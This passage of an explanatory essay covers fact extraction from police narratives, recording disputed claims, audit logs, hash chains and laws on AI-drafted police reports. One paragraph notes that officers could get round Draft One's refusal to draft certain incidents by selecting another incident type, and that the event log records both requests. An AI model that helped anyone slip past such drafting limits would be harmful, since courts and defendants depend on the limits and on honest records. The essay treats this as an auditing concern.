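| What was the entry point or damage? | 0 | None calculated |

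The system and the reviewers agreed on forced entry in two of five narratives (40%). The paper also reports precision and recall of 50% each, but on four narratives. Those figures are only possible if the system correctly found one forced entry, reported one that the reviewers did not see, missed one that they did, and correctly found none in the fourth narrative. The paper does not explain why the fifth is missing. Most reviewers may have answered "Not clear" for it, since the researchers mention cases in which the system found forced entry but the reviewers considered the evidence uncertain.

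The perfect scores are also weak evidence, because a system that gave the right answer only 55% of the time would match the reviewers on all five narratives in about one test out of 20. The evidence is even weaker for the two questions with fewer clear majorities.

The entry-point question may have failed because its options included both "window" and "glass", so reviewers who agreed that somebody had smashed a window could still choose different answers. The system did not cause this disagreement, but its entry-point slot has the same problem, and there is now no human answer to compare it with.

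Reviewers answered questions about whole narratives, so the questionnaire also did not test whether each linked sentence supported its fact.

The researchers warn that OCR, redaction, abbreviations and differences in writing style can make extraction less reliable, and that placeholders may confuse descriptions of unknown people. They plan to improve how the system matches repeated mentions of the same person or object, and to compare it with a language model. They also say that nobody should use it to draw conclusions about investigations, rank police officers or make decisions about individuals without human review. They don't list monthly counts of forced entries among these uses, but such a count would depend on the question where the system and the reviewers agreed least.

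## Contradictions, inferred facts and the conclusions built on them

The Rochester program revises its rules when facts conflict, and another program could instead delete one of the two facts. Both methods destroy evidence when the conflict is in the testimony itself. Suppose a second neighbour told the officer that she saw a man in a blue jacket in the alley that evening. A defence lawyer would want to know that the neighbours disagree, because it affects how far a court can rely on either of them. A database with a single field for the jacket has to drop one colour, and the source link will lead to a sentence that supports whichever colour it keeps.

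### Recording who said what

The alternative is to store claims, each with its speaker, source passage and status. With the second neighbour's statement added, S3 to S5 yield four claims:

| Claim | Speaker | Passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a grey jacket was in the alley | First neighbour, to V, who told the officer | S3 | Disputed |
| A man in a blue jacket was in the alley | Second neighbour, to the officer | Her statement | Disputed |
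| Somebody stole V's laptop | V, to the officer | S4 | Withdrawn by V in S5 |
| The laptop was at V's office | V, by phone | S5 | Unchallenged |

The status describes how a claim relates to the other claims, not whether it is true. The last claim, for example, is unchallenged, but nobody went to the office to check. The withdrawn claim stays in the record because V did once report a theft, which might matter to an insurer. The speaker column must list the whole chain of speakers, because the first neighbour's words reached the officer through V and the second neighbour's did not.

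Keeping both accounts also protects the investigation. In *Sensemaking software for crime analysis*, a thesis on software for Dutch crime analysts, van den Braak (2010) warns that investigators are prone to tunnel vision, groupthink and confirmation bias, which can lead to miscarriages of justice. If the database keeps only the grey jacket, investigators have one less reason to doubt their first theory.

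Even an honest speaker may know only part of an event. *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) introduces a labelling scheme for complaints about online trade fraud. Buyers typically report that they sent money and received nothing. They don't know whether the seller received the money or posted the goods, because a bank or courier may have failed. The scheme therefore treats sending and receiving as separate events, each with a sender, a recipient, an object and a mark for true, false or unclear. "We have transferred €100" is labelled as a sending event, which leaves open whether the money arrived. Recording "payment completed" instead would go beyond what the buyer knows.

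### Checking narratives against coded fields

A narrative can also conflict with the coded fields of its own record. Two studies tested automatic checks for such conflicts on the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US database of suicides, homicides and some other deaths. Staff fill in more than 600 fields per case from death certificates, coroners' files and police reports. According to the system's official report, *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, they also write the short narratives. Agreement between a field and a narrative is weak evidence that either is correct, since both would repeat an error in the police file. Two people independently code only about 5% of cases.

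*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-70B to decide whether a circumstance, such as an eviction or a depressed mood, was present in the narrative of a suicide, given the coding manual's definition of that circumstance. Across 50 yes/no fields, the model matched the existing codes 85% of the time on samples with equal numbers of yes and no, and 82% on a random sample. It did best on concrete events involving guns and worst on fields such as mental health and relationship problems.

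A suicide prevention expert coded 300 cases from six difficult fields without seeing the model's or the abstractor's answers. The model and the abstractor had disagreed on half of these cases and agreed on the other half. The expert found that the abstractor's code contradicted the narrative in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements. A disagreement is a useful warning, but the expert sided with the abstractor in the other 62% of disagreements.

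Reviewing only the disagreements would also miss many wrong codes. Suppose the model disagrees with the abstractors on 1,000 of 3,000 records, which is roughly its rate on the hardest fields. At the expert's rates, those 1,000 records would contain 380 wrong codes, and the other 2,000 would contain 260 more.

The researchers also examined 100 of the model's errors on two mental health fields. In 88% of the cases where the model missed a circumstance, the evidence was in only the coroner's narrative or only the police's. In 70% of the cases where it wrongly added one, it cited something like money trouble or conflict with other people, which the manual does not accept as evidence of a mental health problem. The narrative did mention the money trouble, so a source link would have led to a real passage.

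An earlier study, *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), checked the existing codes against one another. The researchers mixed one state's records with records from other states and divided them into five parts. They trained BioBERT, a small language model for medical text, on four parts and used it to predict the codes in the fifth, rotating until every record had a prediction. They repeated this with new random divisions and flagged a record once five predictions had contradicted its code.

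For family relationship crises in Ohio, the method flagged 159 of 1,077 records. Two trained annotators confirmed that 89 of the codes were wrong, and 87 of those should have recorded a crisis but did not. Correcting all 89 would raise the number of recorded crises in the set by 18%, from 470 to 555.

The annotators checked only flagged records, so the number of wrong codes that the method missed is unknown. A model trained on existing codes will learn any mistake that most abstractors make and repeat it. The prompt used by Ranjit and colleagues avoids this because it starts from the manual, although the model did not always follow it. BioBERT reads only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 5% of the records were longer. Such a model could miss a retraction at the end of a long police narrative.

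Some mismatches reflect different definitions or standards rather than errors. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* found that some coders classed accidents at the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors. *Why Do We Agree to Disagree?* compared coroners' findings of intentional self-harm in Queensland with those of a suicide register, and found that part of the disagreement arose because coroners apply a stricter legal standard. Overwriting one finding with the other would lose information, because the two mean slightly different things. A police record should likewise keep both the value from the field and the value from the narrative, each with its source and definition.

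### Labelling inferred facts

An inferred fact needs a link to the rule that produced it as well as to the text. An auditor may accept every word of S1 and S2 and still reject the step from a splintered frame to a forced door. Here are three facts that a program might infer from the burglary report:

| Inferred fact | Label | Rule | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody forced the rear door | Made by a rule | An open door and a splintered frame indicate force | S1, S2 |
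| Nothing except the laptop was missing | Read from silence | Complainants name everything they have missed | S1 to S5, all searched |
| The laptop in S5 is the laptop in S4 | Assumed identity | "The laptop" means the last laptop mentioned | S4, S5 |

Rochester's time links, which were made by rules, would carry the first label, and the Slovak driver's valid licence would carry the second. Any later document can mention something that earlier ones left out, so a supplementary report should prompt a new check of any facts inferred from such omissions, even if the report concerns something else.

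The assumption that two mentions refer to the same person or thing is easy to overlook because software tends to merge the mentions without storing a separate fact. V's withdrawal depends on such an assumption. If she owns two laptops, S5 might be about the other one, and the report of theft would stand. The Rochester program decides that some mentions match before it parses a sentence. According to *Ontology for Policing*, the redaction step gives every mention of the same person the same placeholder. A father and son who share a name could become one "[PERSON_1]", and nothing in the redacted text would reveal the mistake.

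Treating two suspects as different people is also an inference. Rochester's rule does this for any two unknown suspects, even if no witness said they were different. If the neighbours in the burglary saw the same man, they disagree about his jacket, but if they saw two men, they may both be right and the status "disputed" is wrong. A program should therefore be able to store "same", "different" or "not known". If it stores "not known", the number of men in the alley is one or two, and a monthly total should keep that range.

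### Tracing a conclusion to its base facts

A *base fact* is one that a program takes from a passage, a coded field or somebody's answer without applying a rule. The program may then apply several rules to get from base facts to a conclusion. A list of all the sentences used would show where the conclusion came from, but not which sentences could be removed without losing it. Storing every set of base facts that is sufficient for the conclusion is more useful.

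Suppose the officer also ticked a box for forced entry. The base facts are then *D*, the open door (S1); *P*, the apparently splintered frame (S2); *L*, the stolen laptop (S4); and *F*, the ticked box. The program has two rules:

- **R1.** An open door and a splintered frame indicate forced entry.
- **R2.** Forced entry and a stolen item make a burglary with theft.

To find the sufficient sets for a rule's conclusion, the program takes one sufficient set for each condition, merges them and adds the rule itself:

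{*R*} ∪ *E*₁ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ

Here *E*₁ to *E*ₙ are the sets chosen for the rule's *n* conditions. The program does this for every combination and discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.

| Conclusion | Sufficient sets at first | After V withdraws the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | {*D*} | {*D*} |
| Forced entry | {*D*, *P*, R1} and {*F*} | {*D*, *P*, R1} and {*F*} |
| Burglary with theft | {*D*, *P*, *L*, R1, R2} and {*F*, *L*, R2} | None |

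When V phones, the program deletes every set that contains *L*. "Burglary with theft" then has no sets left, so the program removes it from the list of current conclusions. "Open door" is unaffected. The same method works for rules. If the force decides that R1 is unsound, the program deletes the sets that contain R1, and the ticked box is then the only remaining support for forced entry.

An empty cell means that the conclusion has no support left, not that it is false. "No theft took place" would need its own support, such as the inferred fact that nothing except the laptop was missing. A second set does not necessarily add strength. The officer probably ticked the box after looking at the same frame, so the two sets for forced entry may amount to one observation. The sets can also become numerous. A rule with three conditions, each with four sufficient sets, can produce 64 combinations.

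Sufficient sets are not enough when a rule has exceptions. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) gives an example adapted from a Dutch police system that identifies fraudulent web shops. A complaint counts against a shop if the shop also has a suspicious web address and no entry in the trade register. If the complainant retracts the complaint, the rule no longer applies, unless the police already know the owner. The base fact is still true after the retraction, because somebody did file a complaint. The record must therefore also show which facts would defeat a conclusion and which would restore it.

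### How the Dutch police assess fraud complaints

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used a system that reasons with exceptions. It helps people report online trade fraud. At its launch, Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting* reported that the police received 42,000 such complaints a year, about 10,000 of which turned out not to describe a crime. Earlier research had trained a classifier to accept or discard complaints. It worked fairly well, but its reasons were, for example, that the words "never" and "tickets" occurred in the text. Schraagen and colleagues wanted reasons that made legal sense, such as that the complainant had paid for tickets and the seller had not delivered them.

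The complainant first describes what happened. Daphne Odekerken, who helped develop the system, explains the next steps in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). Programs that search for fixed text patterns extract the base facts. The system then applies 43 rules, all of which allow exceptions, to reach provisional conclusions on seven topics. It can ask the complainant about 30 facts. The complainant must confirm the extracted facts, according to the *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

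Schraagen and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with four simplified rules:

1. If the goods did not arrive and the buyer waited a reasonable time, the seller did not send them.
2. If the seller gave a false address, there was deception.
3. If the seller used a false website, there was deception.
4. If the buyer paid, the seller did not send the goods and there was deception, it was fraud.

Suppose the buyer paid, waited and received nothing, and the seller's address was false. Rules 1, 2 and 4 lead to the conclusion of fraud. The buyer then finds a courier's note that the parcel went back to the sender because nobody was at home. All the earlier base facts remain true, but the note shows that the seller sent something. This defeats "not sent", so the conclusion of fraud no longer follows. The conclusion of deception still holds because it depends only on the false address.

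The system calls a chain of rules leading to a conclusion an *argument*, and arguments with incompatible conclusions can attack each other. The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It rejects the arguments that these attack, accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In slides on the system, Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, distinguish four possible results for a claim:

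| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | The program accepts an argument for the claim | Deception, after the courier's note |
| Out | Accepted arguments attack every argument for it | Fraud, after the courier's note |
| Blocked | There are arguments for it, but the program accepts none, and no accepted argument attacks at least one of them | Fraud, if an equally strong rule says that trusted shops do not commit fraud |
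| Unsatisfiable | There is no argument for the claim | Deception, before anyone mentions a false address or website |

A provisional conclusion may change with the next answer, so the system has to decide when to stop asking. It stops when every topic is *stable*. If *K* is the set of known facts and *Q* the set of facts it could ask about, a claim is stable if its result is the same for every consistent set *K*′ with

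*K* ⊆ *K*′ ⊆ *Q*

Before the buyer finds the courier's note, the fraud claim is defended but unstable, because evidence that the seller sent the goods would defeat it. After the note, the claim is out, and no further answer can change that under these four rules. Some questions are pointless even while a claim is unstable. For example, once the false address has established deception, a false website would add nothing. Police experts have therefore put the questions in order, and the system asks the first one that could still help to settle a topic.

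Checking every possible combination of future answers quickly becomes impractical. Ten open yes/no questions, each of which may also remain unanswered, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The developers use a faster approximation, which is always right when it labels a claim stable but sometimes misses a stable claim. The system will then probably ask an unnecessary question, which is better than reaching a conclusion too early.

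A stable conclusion can still be overturned if the complainant takes back an earlier answer, as V did, because the definition of stability lets the system add facts to *K* but never remove them. In Odekerken and colleagues' design, arguments also cannot attack base facts. If the text search mistakes "I never paid" for a payment, the reasoning treats the payment as certain, and only the complainant can catch the error, when asked to confirm the fact. The police's web-shop system handles this better because *Q* includes an analyst's possible corrections, so a conclusion remains unstable if a correction could still change it.

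A wrong result has limited consequences in the intake system, because complainants may ignore the advice and the police process every report filed. According to the Algorithm Register, the system can also explain which legal rules led to a question. The register gives no error rate for the extraction and doesn't mention links to the complainant's sentences, although the original design was meant to explain each base fact by the sentence it came from.

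Writing the rules is hard. In Scheffers's *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, five researchers in AI and law tried it for about 75 minutes, and one group got stuck on whether an unsupported fact was false or merely unknown. One of the participants' rules infers an intention to benefit unlawfully if the buyer paid and did not receive anything. If "did not receive" covers complaints that don't mention delivery, the rule infers unlawful intent from every complaint that mentions only a payment. The participants were not fraud specialists, but police staff who write such rules will have to make the same choice.

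### A design that rejects facts without a source

*Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) describes a design that explicitly separates false from unknown by giving every fact one of four states: verified, violated, missing or uncertain. A verified or violated fact must cite at least one source, with a document identifier, a short excerpt and, for PDFs, a page number. Without a source, it fails validation. If a rule needs a fact that the program did not extract, the system marks that fact as missing.

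Fixed code then makes the decision. A single violated fact means the document does not meet the requirement. If no fact is violated, a single missing fact gives "missing information", and a single uncertain fact gives "uncertain". The document passes only if every required fact is verified. The system also sends doubtful cases to an expert, but this never changes the decision, so an auditor can examine the decision and the referral separately.

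In the burglary case, a rule for "burglary with theft" would require a stolen item. If the program extracted none, it would report missing information, whereas HermiT would assume that an unnamed item existed. If the program read S5, it could mark the item as violated and cite V's phone call. If it missed S5, it would mark the item as verified and cite S4, and the conclusion would be accepted because it had a genuine source. Requiring a source would also rule out inferring a valid licence from the absence of any mention of one, unless the police force counted a record of the searched text as a source.

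Whether the requirement improves decisions is unknown. Mushkani and colleagues built it into their software, but the answers in their experiment did not include a source for each finding. They tested language models on 160 tasks from 29 construction projects. In the main test, the models passed on average 41% to 52% of the documents that experts had found defective, depending on which page images they received. A document passed if the model listed no defects, so missing a problem had the same effect as checking and finding none. A police force that copied the design would have to make the program report on every required fact, including those it could not find.

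It would also have to change how the design identifies facts. The software doesn't allow two facts to have the same identifier, which prevents accidental duplicates but also prevents it from storing two answers to "jacket colour". Including the speaker in the identifier would let the software store both the grey jacket and the blue one.

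## Validation logs and the laws that require them

Source links and statuses show what currently supports a fact, but not how it got into the database. Suppose a records officer notices S5, where V says that her laptop is at her office, and deletes the entry for the stolen laptop. The database is now correct, but a prosecutor cannot learn from it that it listed a theft for two days, which program added the theft, or who searched for burglaries with theft during that time. The validation log has to record this history in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct it without asking anyone involved.

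### A log entry for the stolen laptop

The table below shows an example of such an entry, with invented dates, versions and codes. The *fingerprint*, also called a hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character produces a different code.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | No. 3: stolen item = laptop |
| Document | Burglary report, version 1, fingerprint 7c1e… |
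| Passage | Characters 146 to 173, "V reported her laptop stolen" |
| Program | Extraction model of 12 January 2026, prompt 8, form 4 |
| Raw output | Item: laptop. Status: stolen. Quotation: "V reported her laptop stolen" |
| Verbatim check | 3 March, 09:14: passed |
| Support check against S4 | 3 March, 09:14: passed |
| Search for contradicting passages | Not run |
| Viewed by | Crime analyst 212, 4 March, 16:20, in a search for burglaries with theft |
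| Correction | Records officer 87, 5 March, 11:32: status changed from "stolen" to "withdrawn" |
| Reason | V said the laptop was at her office (characters 176 to 225) |
| Approval | Supervisor 31, 5 March, 14:05 |

The log marks the search for contradicting passages as "Not run", which explains the error: the system tested S4 but never looked for a passage that contradicted it. If the log recorded only failed checks, an auditor would find no failures and might assume that the system had done the search.

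The raw output shows whether a mistake came from the model or a later step. If the model returned "reported stolen" and another program shortened this to "stolen", that program would need fixing. The log has to store the raw output because a later run may not reproduce it, and the supplier may withdraw the model. For a grammar-based system like Rochester's, the log entry needs to record the versions of the parser, the ontology and the rule templates instead of a model and a prompt.

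The fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that a document is the one the program read. Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the text, so the police also have to keep the document.

The correction adds to the entry without overwriting the old value. The reason given for it cites a passage that a reader can check, which would not be possible if the reason were only "data error". The force can use the record of the analyst's search to identify who needs to be told that the theft has been removed.

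### Hash chains

Anyone who can edit a log can also falsify it. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including in each entry the fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, ‖ joins two texts end to end, and H is a fingerprint function such as SHA-256. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version shows the effect. Each entry has a number, and its fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the entry's number, and dividing by 97. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

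| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 30 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact created | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Support check | 30 | 53 | 54 |
| Correction | 45 | 90 | 3 |

An outsider who wrote down the last fingerprint, 90, can recalculate the chain later. If the result is 3, somebody has altered the log. Finding other entries that produce 90 is easy with the toy function, but there is no publicly known practical way to do this for SHA-256.

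The outside copy is essential because, if the police hold the only copy, they can change an entry, recalculate all the later fingerprints and present a chain that looks intact. A court or an inspectorate could hold the latest fingerprint without learning anything about the cases in the log. If the police send it every night, they can still rewrite the current day's entries unnoticed, but not earlier ones.

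With an outside copy, the chain proves that the entries up to that point are unaltered and in their original order, but not that they are true. If the records officer gave a false reason for the correction, the chain preserves that reason. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody logged leaves no gap. For example, if an officer pastes a statement into a chatbot on a private phone, the chain will have no record of it.

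### US state laws on AI-drafted reports

None of the laws discussed here requires a hash chain. The American ones cover software that writes police reports, but they also matter for extraction because a drafted report becomes the case narrative from which another program extracts facts. If the drafting software wrote "The frame appeared splintered" and the extracted fact "forced entry" is linked to that sentence, the officer may have only approved the source sentence, not written it.

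California has the most detailed of these laws, *Penal Code section 13663*. It requires police agencies to have a policy under which any official report written with AI names the program and states, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the program and which footage it used. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to the public radio station KVPR (2025). A State Assembly analysis names the state's public defenders' association as the bill's sponsor.

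Utah's shorter 2025 law requires a notice on reports that contain AI-generated content and requires authors to confirm that they checked the reports for accuracy. A 2026 Virginia bill would go further than California's law, but in February a committee postponed it to the next session, according to BillTrack50's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use* (2026).

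| Requirement | Utah | California | Virginia bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the police used AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First AI draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the person who used AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes after the first draft | No | No | Yes |
| Footage used | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of each sentence | No | No | No |

An earlier version of California's bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. Under the final text, a defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report and see which words changed, but not when or why. The lawyer might see that "The frame was splintered" became "appeared splintered", for example, but not whether somebody changed it after watching the footage again. To check the new wording, the lawyer has to search the whole recording, because the law doesn't require a link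 from the sentence to the moment it describes.

California's definition of AI also leaves out most extraction. It covers programs that draft narratives from body-camera or car-camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. A program that reads finished reports and stores facts such as "stolen item = laptop" falls outside the definition, even if thousands of searches depend on it.

### What Axon's Draft One keeps

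In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One, a program made by the police supplier Axon that drafts reports from body-camera audio. Draft One saved neither its original draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the program had written.

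EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but an Axon product manager had confirmed this finding at a public discussion. The manager called it a design choice and said Axon did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor records one author's thinking, while Draft One combines the work of two. EFF's argument seems stronger, because a court can question an officer about their own earlier wording, but not about a model's.

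Draft One now has an option to keep the original draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May. The company had announced the option for December 2025 in response to new legislation. It is limited to US law enforcement and is off by default. Draft One still doesn't keep the versions that an officer edits after accepting the draft.

The program also doesn't keep the details that officers give it. Officers can speak or type these before generating a draft, and the program works them into the text, but the log records only that the officer added something. If the draft says that somebody forced V's rear door and nobody says so on the recording, the officer may have added it or the model may have made it up, and the saved draft doesn't show which.

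Some settings can delete drafts earlier than California's law allows. If an agency has drafts deleted together with the footage but keeps reports longer than footage, it will lose the drafts while the reports remain in use. Axon's guide warns against this combination. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative during a partial sealing deletes the whole original draft unless somebody downloads it first.

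The event log can still reveal misuse. It records the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. If the program will not draft a report on one type of incident and the officer then selects another, the log shows both requests. The acknowledgement is a weaker record because officers can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before they have to sign anything. AI-written text can therefore enter a report without a signature in the log.

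EFF also found that some agencies could not list which of their reports came from Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 by searching for the notice at the end of each report. The 2026 guide describes a usage report covering all of an agency's officers, which should make such a list easier to produce.

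### Two rulings in Maricopa County

A notice that AI helped write a report can damage a case if nobody can say what the AI contributed. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, describes such a case from Arizona. On 29 October, police arrested a man who had allegedly driven at more than 100 mph and smelled of alcohol. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that the program Truleo AI had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer.

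Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, had to decide whether there was *probable cause* (reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed an offence). He wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations, and released the man, who then missed his trial date.

A second ruling involved Draft One. According to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), police in Gilbert arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives said she had held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because the account mentioned no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the court knew little about what the AI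 had contributed.

According to Axon's guide, Draft One is switched off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest. If Gilbert started with those defaults, either the department had changed them or the officer entered different details. Axon's logs should show which happened, because they record changes to the settings and the details entered with each request.

The county prosecutor's office sent police agencies a suggested notice on 10 November, two days before the Gilbert arrest. In its email, the office admitted that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges expected. The notice states that the officer used AI only as a writing aid for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation.

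An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign this truthfully, because Draft One writes the first version of the narrative from a recording. The notice also covers the whole report, so Fenzel could not have learned from it who wrote a particular sentence. Comparing the first draft with the final report would have come closer to showing him that. Both rulings are early, come from one commissioner and don't bind other courts, but they could encourage officers to say less about AI. A log that the officer cannot switch off would make such omissions easier to detect.

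### Logging duties in Europe and the UK

European law requires logs for police databases whether or not they use AI. Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal courts, applies through each member state's legislation. Article 25 requires automated systems to log when somebody collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was involved. For the laptop entry, the log must therefore include these details about the analyst's search. It must also include the correction, but Article 25 doesn't specify what that record must contain and doesn't require the model version, raw output or source passage.

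Article 7 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between personal data based on facts and personal data based on personal assessments. "A neighbour said he saw a man in a grey jacket" records a fact about what somebody said, while "suspect" is an assessment. Storing both as plain values in a database loses this distinction. Article 6 also requires a clear distinction, where possible, between suspects, victims, witnesses and others. Police cannot make that distinction on a form whose only slot for a stranger is "suspect".

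The UK included these duties in its Data Protection Act 2018 but relaxed one of them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Police no longer have to log why they consulted or disclosed personal data, though they must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, who did so. The government argued that someone misusing a database would be unlikely to enter an honest reason. That is plausible for a search, where the only evidence for the reason is the user's word. But a reader can check the reason for correcting an extracted fact against the document, so police forces should keep recording it even if the law does not require it.

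The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of how a system works. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and suppliers and users must generally keep those logs for at least six months, though many prosecutions last longer. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it and override its output.

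Whether these articles cover extraction depends on its purpose. The high-risk uses include assessing the reliability of evidence, profiling people during investigations and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and one example in its preamble is turning unstructured data into structured data. A program that only fills in "stolen item = laptop" might therefore be exempt. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it would not cover a program that used extracted facts to estimate whether the man in the alley was a burglar.

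These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above.

The Act's most specific log requirements concern remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must record the input that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result. These entries are close to a source link with a record of human review, but the Act doesn't list equivalent log requirements for facts extracted from text.

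### Copilot and the Derbyshire investigations

Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (August 2026) reports that police forces in England and Wales were told to halt some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including the preparation of court statements. Alex Murray, who heads the national centre Police.AI, said that forces needed to assess such systems properly first. Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that software for writing witness statements invented some content in the first phase of an earlier trial.

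The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), an announcement from the same month, sets a similar limit for Microsoft Copilot. Officers may use it for administrative work, but not to create, review or edit material that forms part of the evidential process unless their force has specifically approved this. It is unclear whether extraction counts as administrative work. A list of burglaries with forced rear doors may begin as an administrative aid and become part of the evidence once a detective uses it to connect a suspect with several of the burglaries.

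Two investigations in Derbyshire show why the instructions to a model belong in the log. In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported that the Derbyshire force had removed an officer from frontline duties over allegations of using AI to create evidential material in several cases, and was investigating whether this perverted the course of justice. By August, according to Police Professional, several rape convictions were under review. The detective had allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Nobody had brought charges at that point.

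The police watchdog, the IOPC, is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports allegations that the officer used Copilot to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information into it. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 but prohibited entering such information. The IOPC has made no finding. It is unclear from the press reports whether both investigations concern the same person.

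A finished document is poor evidence for either investigation, because the same paragraph could come from a request for a neutral summary or from an instruction to make the case look stronger. Only a record of the prompt and the answer can show which it was. Police Professional's article points out that asking the chatbot afterwards is no substitute, because its explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what happened.

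### The defence's claim to the log

That article also lists questions a defence lawyer might ask: what information the AI received, what it produced, whether somebody checked every claim against the original evidence, and what anyone added or removed. The log entry for the laptop would contain the answers to all of these questions for one fact. The general rules of disclosure determine whether the defence can see the log.

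In England and Wales, the prosecution must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or helping the accused. If the police charged the man in the grey jacket with stealing V's laptop, the correction and its link to S5 would clearly qualify. A log entry showing that software first labelled him a suspect, though no witness had, would probably qualify too.

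In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence favourable evidence that matters to guilt or punishment, but this doesn't help if the evidence no longer exists. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the loss of potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's constitutional rights only if the police acted in bad faith. A defendant would probably struggle to show bad faith if a program deleted every officer's drafts automatically. A law that requires the police to keep drafts therefore helps the defence more than a general right to see whatever the police still have.

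California law requires the first AI draft to be kept but provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. If the draft has "forced the rear door" and the report has "the door was open", a lawyer therefore cannot simply accuse the officer of changing their account. The draft may still show that the program produced a false detail about force and the officer removed it, or that the officer left some other false detail in the report.

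The main objection to keeping all this is the cost, most of which is staff time rather than storage. At the Rochester program's rate of about 15 events per report, 15,000 reports would produce 225,000 log entries. At an assumed 2 kilobytes each, these would take up about 450 megabytes, less than many short videos. But before disclosure, somebody has to find the relevant entries, remove other people's details and answer questions about the rest, which is presumably what Axon's manager meant by "headaches".

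Software may take over some of this work. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports that the British government has accepted 35 of 45 recommendations from a review of disclosure, including legislation on the use of AI. If software selects the documents that the defence sees, the log also has to record the documents the software left out, because the defence cannot ask about a document it does not know exists.

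Privacy is a more serious objection, because a log that keeps every old value also keeps every false accusation. Even if the police delete the man in the grey jacket from the database, the log still lists him as a suspect. Directive 2016/680 allows the logs it requires to be used only for checking that processing is lawful, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings, so analysts should not be able to search them for suspects. Storing a passage's position instead of its words would also reduce the number of copies, but this works only if the document survives.

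Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. To allow deletion, the police can keep sensitive text outside the chain and put only its fingerprint in the chain. They can then delete the text, and the chain still passes its test. If the text is short, such as "laptop", somebody could guess it by computing the fingerprints of likely words and comparing them with the stored one. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and deleting that number together with the text, prevents this.

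### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

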